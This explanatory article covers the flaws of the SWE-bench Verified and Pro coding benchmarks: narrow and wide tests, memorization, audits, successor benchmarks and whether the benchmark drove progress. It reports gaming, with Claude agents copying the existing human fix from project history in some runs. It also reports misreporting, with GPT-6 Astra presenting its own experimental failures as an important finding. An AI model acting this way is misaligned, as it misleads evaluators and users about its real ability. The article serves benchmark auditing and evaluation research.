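Even a correct, unmemorized solution is weak evidence of a model's usefulness if the task is unlike the user's own work. Brand and Denain called Verified one of the best public tests of coding agents in 2025, but said its main limitation was its focus on simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects. The annotators' time estimates and the short gold patches support their description of the fixes as simple.

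The code is familiar because the projects are famous and none of the issues is newer than 2023, so models have had years of public discussion about it to learn from. Agents do best with code they know, and Verified contains little else, so its narrow choice of projects makes the memory problem worse.

Raykar (2025), writing on a software company's blog, pointed out that everything in Verified outside Django is a library, a package that other programmers build on. Verified contains no web applications (Django is a tool for making them), although building and maintaining them is a large part of commercial programming. He also found the benchmark code tidier than the code most people write, and said that a score of 80% did not mean Claude would complete 80% of his own requests at the first attempt. This is one programmer's impression, but it fits the evidence that unfamiliar names alone can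 double the number of actions an agent needs.

Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its website, though it continues to show models' scores.

### Whether the ranking survives

These faults don't necessarily change how models rank. If weak tests add two points to every score, the ranking stays the same, and a buyer choosing between models may care only about the ranking.

For weak tests, the evidence largely supports this view. Yu and colleagues emphasized that their corrections changed 11 of 45 positions on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of 44 on Lite, but the changes were small. On Verified, no score fell by more than 1.6 points and no entry moved more than two places. On Lite, the largest drop was 2.7 points and the largest move was three places. At the top of Verified, Amazon's agent had led devlo, a start-up's agent, by 55.0% to 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo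 lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%.

The three agents that Wang and colleagues examined also kept their order even when every patch that behaved differently from the gold patch counted as a failure, but the gaps between them changed. LearnByInteract's lead over OpenHands shrank from 7.2 points in the official scores to 2.2 points under this strict rule.

Memory is a greater threat to the ranking because it can help one model much more than another. Disguising the repositories lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 11.2 points and DeepSeek's by 6.0. The 5.2-point difference between those drops is larger than the gap between the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in November 2025. GPT-5.4-mini went from 2.2 points ahead of GPT 5.1 to 0.6 behind, though differences this small could be due to chance. DeepSeek remained more than 25 points ahead of both.

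A 20-point lead on Verified therefore probably reflected a real difference in ability, at least at fixing bugs in well-known Python projects. But the two- or three-point leads that companies announced as new records could have come from a few weak tests or from a model having memorized more of Django.

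## How OpenAI withdrew Verified and then its replacement (2026)

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best announced score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark, so it re-examined the tasks it had helped to select in 2024. On 23 February 2026, it published its findings, stopped reporting Verified scores and urged other developers to stop too. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation in July.

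### The audit of Verified

OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them "extremely difficult or impossible" for any model or person. The tests were too narrow in 49 of these tasks and too broad in 26, and the remaining seven had other faults.

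Narrow tests require a detail of the solution that is not in the issue. OpenAI's example is pylint-dev__pylint-4551, from a project that checks Python code for mistakes and includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes that state what kind of value a variable should hold. The programmer who fixed this added a function called get_annotation, and the tests import it by name. If a patch solves the problem without a function of that name, the import fails and none of the tests in that file run. The automatic filter of 2023 was supposed to remove tasks like this, and three annotators read the task in 2024, but it was still included in Verified.

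Wide tests check behavior that the task doesn't describe. The task sympy__sympy-18199 concerns nthroot_mod, a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division matters. The issue was that the function missed the answer 0 when the target number was divisible by the divisor. The original pull request fixed this along with two other issues, and its tests cover all three. Models often made the one change described in the task but failed the tests for the other two.

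OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for o3, so 59.4% is not the share of flawed tasks in Verified as a whole. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, and the other 362 tasks may contain more faults that did not prevent o3 from solving them. Even 16.4% is well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome, since Anthropic held the record of 80.9%, but anyone can check the two examples OpenAI published against the projects' code.

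### What the models could reproduce

OpenAI's second complaint was contamination. It first noticed this in GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, django__django-14725, the tests require an option named edit_only, which the issue does not specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that such an option might have been added in Django 4.1 or 4.2. It therefore had information about a later version of Django that a programmer working from the issue would not have had.

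To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the task's code name, description, gold patch and tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out details. Another model rated how much each answer revealed. GPT-5 could have given the answer away in its questions, so a further model checked the most serious cases for this, and staff read the examples that OpenAI published.

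All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but the published examples are not equally strong:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the code name of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break. It described the issue and wrote out the whole fix, with the right file and line numbers.
- **GPT-5.2** received a code name and part of the issue's title, about a login function that made a needless database query. It wrote the condition that the gold patch adds, word for word. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition a few lines too early, where it could reject some valid logins.
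- **Claude Opus 4.5** received a code name and a short account of an Astropy issue. It named the right file and function and quoted a comment and four lines of code exactly. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they belong to the old version of Astropy, which an agent attempting the task can read anyway.

The Gemini example is hard to explain unless the model had memorized the fix itself, while the Claude example shows only that the model had memorized part of Astropy. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could reproduce, so the probes show contamination in models from three companies but not how much it raised their scores.

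### Passing tasks that should be impossible

If 82 of the 500 tasks were impossible, no model could score more than 83.6%. The record at the time of the audit was 80.9%, just below this limit, so flawed tasks could plausibly explain the slowdown.

Six weeks later, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9%, leaving about 31 tasks unsolved. Even if all 31 were among the 82 flawed ones, Mythos Preview must have solved at least 51 tasks that OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 5, which scored 96.0% in July, solved at least 62 of them.

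One possible explanation is that a model memorized the name get_annotation from later versions of pylint. OpenAI reports evidence that models whose training data included the problems were more likely to pass the underspecified tests.

A model could also have guessed correctly. OpenAI concedes that some models might create a function called get_annotation, and a model familiar with a project's naming conventions is more likely to choose the same name as its maintainers. A careful programmer repairing nthroot_mod might also notice and fix its other two faults. Such guesses reflect some skill, though not the ability to fix the bug as described.

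Finally, OpenAI may have overstated how bad the tasks were. It selected tasks that o3 did not solve *consistently*, so o3 may have solved some of them in some of its 64 attempts. Reviewers in 2024 had also disagreed widely about which tests were unfair. But this can explain only part of the result, because tasks like the pylint one clearly have an unstated requirement.

Anthropic tried to measure how much memorization affected scores. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes how a Claude model compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer had been memorized. Copied code and distinctively worded comments that matched raised the probability, while similarities that any competent solution would share did not. Anthropic then excluded tasks above a given probability and compared the models' scores on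 the rest. According to *Section 6*, from the same set of summaries, Mythos Preview kept its lead wherever Anthropic set the cut-off.

This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models, but it is less informative about the 51 tasks. A model that remembered only the name edit_only could write the rest of the patch itself, and its code might differ enough from the gold patch that the screen would not flag it. The most likely explanation is a mix of memory and informed guessing, but nobody outside the companies can work out the proportions. OpenAI has not released its list of the 82 tasks.

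OpenAI's broader conclusion, that gains on Verified no longer reflected meaningful gains in real programming ability, was too strong. In Anthropic's comparison, Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on Verified and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. The gap was much larger on SWE-bench Pro, where Mythos Preview scored 77.8% and Opus 4.6 scored 53.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*.

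### How Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro was five months old when OpenAI recommended it. Its creators work at Scale AI, a company that also sells evaluation services to AI developers. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases, in three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Open to anyone |
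| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases from start-ups | Private, with published scores |

They tried to prevent contamination in two ways. The start-ups' code had never been public, so models were unlikely to have trained on it. For the open-source parts, they used only projects with copyleft licenses such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. They expected this to discourage companies from training commercial models on the code. This is a weak barrier, since the code is still online and a company may believe the law allows it to train on it anyway. The held-out part is a better safeguard, because if a model did much better on the public tasks than on the held-out ones, developers would know it had been fitted to the public ones.

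The tasks are also larger. Deng and colleagues note that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. They excluded small edits from their own benchmark, where the gold patches average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. No project supplies more than about 100 tasks, so none dominates the score as Django does on Verified.

OpenAI had discarded vague issues when it made Verified, but Scale AI paid people to rewrite such issues. Each of Scale AI's tasks has a problem statement, a list of requirements based on the tests, and, where necessary, the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. In this format, the pylint task would have included an instruction to create get_annotation. Reviewers also removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

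The added detail makes the tests fairer but the work less realistic. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a rival benchmark, reproduces a Pro task about adding Google Books as a data source for the Open Library website. The task's instructions run to 6,008 characters and name about 39 pieces of code, settling many of the design decisions before the agent starts. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure how well a model carries out a detailed specification, not how well it deals with ambiguity.

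### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

Pro looked much harder than Verified in the first results on its public tasks. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, lists scores of 23.3% for GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1 from a time when the best models were scoring above 70% on Verified. Eight months later, the top score on Pro was 80.3%.

Part of the rise came from changes in how Scale AI ran the test, rather than from better models. Scale AI had limited each early attempt to $2 and 50 turns, and noted in October 2025 that these limits lowered the scores. It then began new runs with no cost limit and up to 250 turns. The leaderboard now lists GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 41.8%. The changes therefore account for up to 18.5 of the 57 points.

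The choice of scaffold affected the ranking, as it had on Verified. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organization, tested models from several companies with one simple command-line scaffold. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, its results differ from the developers' own:

| Model | Developer's score | CAIS's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 38.3% |
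| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% |

GPT-5.4 scores higher than Opus 4.6 in the companies' figures but lower in CAIS's. CAIS measured 54.7% for GPT-5.4 and 50.7% for the mini model with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, so most of the mini model's shortfall came from the tools.

Models did worse on start-ups' private code than on public code. Scale Labs reports that Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the commercial ones, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. Models may have memorized some of the public code, but the start-ups' code may also be harder to work with.

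The companies soon began to warn about memorization in their announcements. Ganhotra quotes a note beside GPT-5.5's Pro score in April 2026 that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". In a footnote to the launch of Claude Opus 4.7 the same month, Anthropic said its "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in Verified, Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. OpenAI's probes in February had found less contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch. But the copyleft licenses had not kept the code out of training data.

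### Early warnings about Pro

Criticism of the recommendation began within a day. A programmer who had used Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks urged developers not to switch. The most common fault he reported was tests that were too easy to pass, the opposite of the fault OpenAI had emphasized in Verified. One task asked for a way to register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but the tests still supplied an email address, so they never checked the new feature. In another, the project's code had wrongly treated "is not one of" as "is one of". The project later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark kept the old test, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

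The audit also found requirements that no test checked, so a model could ignore them and still pass. Scale AI's reviewers had added detail to make narrow tests fair, and in some tasks they described far more of the gold patch than the tests needed.

In May, a start-up called Datacurve tried to measure how often Pro's tests misjudged a patch. It drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. One agent failed because the tests imported a helper function that existed only in the human programmer's solution, the same fault as in the pylint task.

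VentureBeat adds the 24% and 8.5% rates to get an error rate of about a third, which is right only if both are shares of all the runs. If the 24% is a share of correct patches and the 8.5% a share of wrong ones, the overall rate is between the two. Datacurve was also launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, and relied on a language model's judgment. But its finding that the tests both rejected correct patches and accepted wrong ones agrees with the earlier audit of different tasks.

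Datacurve also found that some agents copied the existing human fix from the project's history instead of writing their own. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did this in more than 12% of the runs Datacurve reviewed. Copied fixes accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models copied the fix in around 1% of runs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in none. Datacurve reviewed only about 90 runs per model.

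CAIS had found the same behavior and changed its version of the benchmark to prevent it. It scored Opus 4.6 at 56.7%, above Anthropic's own 53.4%, so there is no sign that copying had inflated Anthropic's figure, although the scaffolds differed. The developers of *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a scientific AI model, also altered the official setup before testing. A table that mixes protected and unprotected runs is hardly a fair comparison. In mid-June, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index for this reason and replaced it with DeepSWE.

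### The July audit and the retraction

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two separate ways. In the first, AI agents that could access the code and run the tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five software engineers examined each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis.

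The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. The engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%, with faults of four kinds:

- **Overly strict tests**, the new name for narrow tests, which enforce details the instructions leave out.
- **Underspecified prompts**, OpenAI's new name for the problem of wide tests, which omit requirements that the tests check.
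- **Low-coverage tests**, which let incomplete solutions pass.
- **Misleading prompts**, which point to the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.

In one small contradiction, the description of a task from Open Library asked for one space but the hidden test checked for two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

The engineers gave low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Low coverage raises scores, because a model can pass such a task without remembering or guessing anything. But it can't explain all the passes on broken tasks. Besides the 69 or so tasks whose main fault was low coverage, the engineers listed about 180 with a different main fault. The top score of 80.3% leaves only 144 tasks unsolved, so the best model must have passed at least 36 of those 180.

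The 30% figure could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, or too high, because the engineers knew that every task they saw had been flagged. "Not broken" was not their most common label for any flagged task. OpenAI did not report mixing in unflagged tasks, which would have shown how often the engineers found fault with them too.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro less than five months after making it. It blamed the way both Verified and Pro take their tasks from pull requests. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion, and not to judge every possible solution. Human review had not overcome this, although three people had read every task in Verified, and Scale AI's engineers had rewritten the instructions and checked the tests in Pro. OpenAI named no successor,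 but called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

### What developers turned to

Several such benchmarks already existed. Datacurve's DeepSWE consists of 113 original tasks, so there was no human fix online for a model to memorize. Its prompts are less than half as long as Pro's, but its tasks require over five times as much code. Datacurve wrote the tests to check what the instructions specify, and in its own audit they accepted 0.3% of wrong patches and rejected 1.1% of correct ones. GPT-5.5 led in May with 70%, sixteen points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5, which scores 39% on Pro, solved none of the tasks.

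Original tasks can still contain mistakes. *Auditing DeepSWE*, an outside check, reports that four of the 113 reference solutions fail their own tests. The wide gaps between models also narrowed, and by early October four models from four companies scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on a revised version of the benchmark.

That crowding was one reason for a benchmark from Toptal, a company that hires out freelance programmers. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 tasks, 76 of them private, written by engineers who knew the projects well. A typical request has 148 words and a reference solution that changes 471 lines. An agent earns partial credit for each requirement it meets, but the engineer who wrote the task can mark some requirements as essential and cap the score of an agent that misses one. An agent that meets requirements worth 85% of the credit but misses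 an essential one with a 60% cap scores 60%. An agent that breaks an absolute rule, such as a ban on changing the project's own tests, scores zero.

Before release, the team checked that each reference solution earned full credit and the unchanged code earned none. For nearly half the tasks, they also wrote extra patches to test the grading, including correct alternatives and attempts to cheat. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap that could be due to chance. Only about a quarter of either model's runs earned full credit. The scores don't measure the success rate on everyday work, because the team chose the final tasks for being hard for current models.

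Other benchmarks judge whether a project would accept the code, as METR had asked maintainers to do. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how Cognition had more than 20 maintainers write 150 tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Grading covers correctness, style, the agent's own tests, and whether the agent changed more than necessary. If the agent's function name differs from the one in the reference solution, a language model can adapt the tests to fit, which would have solved the pylint problem. In June, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

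In one of those tasks, the agent had to send every warning in a program through a new function. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line of these warnings, so the maintainer counted this as a reason to refuse the patch. Ordinary tests would have missed the weakness, but another maintainer might have accepted the code and asked for a small correction.

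Cognition keeps the tasks private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from auditing them as they audited Pro. Cognition also sells its own agent, Devin. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the benchmark "Not enough info". Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench also grades quality, but its dataset is public. Opus 4.8 has the top score there too, at 24.0%.

Scale AI itself moved beyond bug fixes. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) presents 284 tasks in which agents answer questions about a codebase, write tests, or refactor code (reorganize it without changing what it does). The grading software runs an agent's tests on working code, where they should pass, and again with the part they are meant to check disabled, where they should fail. If only tests had counted, all the models would have passed 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks, but many patches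 left old code behind or did only half the reorganization. GPT-5.4 had the best overall result, 43.5%. A language model grades what tests can't check, so the score depends on that model's judgment.

Benchmarks on private company code come closest to the work that customers pay for. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on code licensed from real businesses. One task was to fix a billing system so that it charged the right tax and exempted the right customers. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, each attempted eight times, so the five-point lead amounts to four more successful runs out of 80.

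| Benchmark | Tasks | Open to outside checking | Best score at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 | All tasks | 70% (May 2026) |
| FrontierCode | 150 | None | 13.4% on the hardest 50 (June 2026) |
| SWE Atlas | 284 | All tasks | 43.5% |
| Real-SWE | 10 | Private code | 38.8% (September 2026) |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 100 | 24 tasks | 67.3% (October 2026) |

Developers' internal tests, such as OpenAI's Expert-SWE, are the hardest to assess. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* announcement uses a chart of scores on an internal coding test to show that the new model does more with each token. An internal test can match a company's real needs and stay out of other companies' training data. But the company chooses the tasks, runs the test and decides whether to publish the result, and readers cannot look for the kind of faults that outsiders found in Verified and Pro.

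### An audit trail for every score

In an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". He says anyone who publishes a score should also report how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what was done to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they should report a second score for that part. He wants the same rules for companies' internal tests.

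The second score would have been useful for Verified. When Claude Opus 4.5 set the record of 80.9%, it left about 95 tasks unsolved. Its score on the 418 tasks not found to be flawed could have been anywhere from 77%, if it passed all 82 flawed tasks, to nearly 97%, if it failed them all. A score of 97% would have meant that the benchmark was almost exhausted, while 77% would have meant that models still had considerable room to improve on it. OpenAI could calculate the true figure for any model whose individual results it has, but nobody else can, because it didn't publish the task-by-task verdicts from either audit.

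Publishing those verdicts would reveal the unstated names that tests require, which the next generation of models could use to pass them. That hardly matters for a benchmark that its own auditor has abandoned. For a private one such as FrontierCode, a sensible compromise would be to let independent reviewers see the tasks and publish only their totals. An audit trail also doesn't guarantee a good review. Deng and colleagues had described Pro's checks in detail and published all 731 public tasks, and OpenAI still recommended the benchmark before auditing it.

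## Whether SWE-bench steered agent development or only recorded it

Coding agents improved greatly in the years when companies were advertising their SWE-bench scores. The benchmark may have sped up that improvement, or it may only have recorded progress that had other causes. The claim that it accelerated coding agents depends on three premises:

- Developers chose what to work on by its effect on the SWE-bench score.
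- That work made agents better at other tasks, and not only at the test.
- Without SWE-bench, the same improvement would have come noticeably later.

The claim fails if any of these is false. There is good evidence that the score influenced developers, mixed evidence of a wider benefit, and little evidence about what would have happened without the benchmark.

### How developers used the score

The evidence that SWE-bench steered development is most direct for scaffolds, because their builders described their methods. SWE-agent's creators chose its settings based on scores on development tasks, and other teams then raised the same models' scores by redesigning the scaffold. Together, these efforts raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on Lite about tenfold. Several Chinese companies have also reported training models on large numbers of tasks in SWE-bench's format. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have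 published much less about their training.

*Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, an article in Communications of the ACM, explains why most companies evaluate their coding products with a test they can run before release. The real measure of a product is how well it serves its users, but companies learn this late, and some users have to put up with bad versions in the meantime. The article also notes that researchers had recently been trying to raise models' scores on SWE-bench, as they had with HumanEval only a couple of years earlier. Researchers evidently follow whichever benchmark is current, so a new one can shift their attention from writing single functions to repairing whole projects.

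Some of SWE-bench's creators believe that benchmarks steer AI development. Shunyu Yao, who worked on both SWE-bench and SWE-agent, argued in the 2025 essay *The Second Half* that AI had reached half-time. In Yao's account, researchers made progress in the first half by inventing training methods, but reinforcement learning now works on so many kinds of task that deciding what AI should learn to do, and how to measure real progress, matters more than finding a better training method. If Yao is right, people who write benchmarks have a good deal of influence over what models learn. They also have an interest in believing this, so their opinion is weaker evidence than the records of what developers did.

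Staff at the AI companies also treat the choice of test as important. In an interview with Latent Space about the end of Verified, Mia Glaese of OpenAI said she wanted the next coding evaluations to cover longer tasks, open-ended design decisions, the building of real products and how easy the code is to maintain. She also wanted experts to do some of the grading, and evidence of how people use the results. This does not prove that OpenAI trains its models towards its evaluations, because a company that only wanted to observe its models would want the same things.

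A benchmark score can also rise without anyone working towards it. In May 2026 John Yang and his colleagues released ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild real software, such as the SQLite database, from scratch and without internet access. Every model on the leaderboard scored 0% at launch, and a week later GPT-5.5 became the first to solve a task, according to Snorkel AI. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 in April, so it could not have trained the model in response to ProgramBench, which recorded an ability the model already had.

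Few people paid attention to SWE-bench until Cognition used it to advertise Devin in March 2024, so it is unlikely to have influenced agent development much before then.

### Whether agents improved at other work

A rising SWE-bench score cannot show that agents improved beyond SWE-bench. That requires tests that other people designed, on other tasks.

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

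Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the agent's horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If b is 1, it has a 20% chance on a task four times as long as its horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks the agent can manage, not how long it works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

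METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and some are private, so a model could not do well on them by remembering fixes from Django. METR's horizon for the best models in March 2025 was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026 that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

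Outside analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which come from few attempts for some tasks and from estimates for others. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less certain. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could mean anything from 12 to 62 hours.

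The time-horizon scale may also exaggerate progress in the period that matters most here, when developers were competing over scaffolds. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the leading horizon was an hour in March 2025 and had been doubling every four months, it passed two minutes in mid-2023 and 30 minutes in late 2024. SWE-bench, Devin and SWE-agent all launched between those dates.

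Like SWE-bench tasks, METR's standard tasks are also self-contained, clearly specified and checkable by software. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running tests. Its study of SWE-bench patches similarly found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

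The November update added some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level.

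Epoch AI, which had reviewed SWE-bench Verified in 2025, tested models on its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the output by the standards they apply to human work, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% in October.

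The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Hong and colleagues stress that 65% does not mean two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and someone still has to find and correct the mistakes. However, Epoch had dropped one task from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt. The group now partly automates that step in its daily work.

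Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two models are roughly level on the index Epoch calculates from many benchmarks, so a customer who relied on benchmark results would have seen little difference between them.

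The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields even further from SWE-bench, including architecture, animation and audio. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The testers had given the newer models better scaffolds, so the models account for only part of the rise. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI systems that improve on this index and two similar benchmarks to become more useful in practice, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

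Agents improved on SWE-bench, METR's tasks and freelance work during the same period, but better models would have raised performance on all three even if no one had worked on SWE-bench.

Training experiments provide causal evidence because researchers can compare the same model before and after training. When Surge AI trained a model on issue-fixing and command-line tasks, the model also improved at building new features and complete systems. The JetBrains-led study found little benefit, and some harm, when models trained to fix issues had to write or repair code in a single reply. Practice on this kind of task can therefore improve an agent's performance on other work that involves exploring a project and checking the result. Neither experiment shows how much of the progress since 2024 came from such practice.

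### Whether the progress needed SWE-bench

The evidence on whether SWE-bench steered agent development is indirect, because nobody can observe how agents would have developed from 2023 onward without it. That evidence comes mainly from companies' other reasons for building coding agents.

Customers and investors wanted coding tools before SWE-bench was well known. OpenAI's Codex models powered GitHub Copilot two years before the benchmark came out, and Cognition had raised money before it announced Devin's SWE-bench score. Investors valued Cognition far more highly after the launch, but the launch also included impressive videos, so the score was not the only possible reason.

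Commercial demand explains why companies wanted better agents, but engineers still needed a test to decide details such as which of two search commands to keep. SWE-agent's creators could make such decisions because they had SWE-bench to run. Strong demand therefore does not show that the benchmark was unnecessary, though it does suggest that companies would have paid for another test if this one had not been free.

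Programming also suits reinforcement learning, because software can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies had deliberately worked on both subjects, and answers in mathematics are also easy to check automatically. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools and so differs from most recent training setups. But Epoch had only about a year of earlier results for that benchmark and could have missed a change.

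AI progress sped up in mathematics as well as programming, though SWE-bench contributed nothing to mathematics. If SWE-bench had been the main cause of progress in programming, there would be no reason to expect mathematics to speed up too. Reinforcement learning on answers that software can check explains the progress in both fields. But mathematics had popular benchmarks of its own, so the comparison cannot show whether companies would have made the same progress without any public benchmarks.

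*The Second Half* also gives a reason to doubt that any one benchmark was essential. Yao writes that a single reinforcement learning recipe now works for software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics, control of a mouse and keyboard, and answering long questions. A company with this recipe needs tasks and a way to score them, and GitHub could supply plenty of both without SWE-bench. This is in slight tension with Yao's view that evaluation now matters most, but both can be true if benchmarks are important as a group and individually replaceable.

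METR's older data contain no obvious jump. Its first analysis covered models released from early 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential curve fitted them much better than a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate keeps rising. But most of that period came before SWE-bench and only the last year came after Devin's launch, and companies did not release the first large training sets of this kind until 2025 and 2026. The test is therefore too crude to rule out a modest effect.

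Without SWE-bench, a substitute would plausibly have appeared several months to a year later, though this is a matter of judgment. Yang and Jimenez sketched the benchmark in a day and built it in a few months from public material, and other groups soon made similar ones, some by copying the method, which suggests a short wait. But the same material had been available throughout the two years when HumanEval was the standard test, which suggests a longer one. SWE-bench probably had the most effect on the scaffolds of 2024, when small teams depended on a free test, and less on the training of 2025 and 2026, when large companies had the money and methods to create their own tasks.

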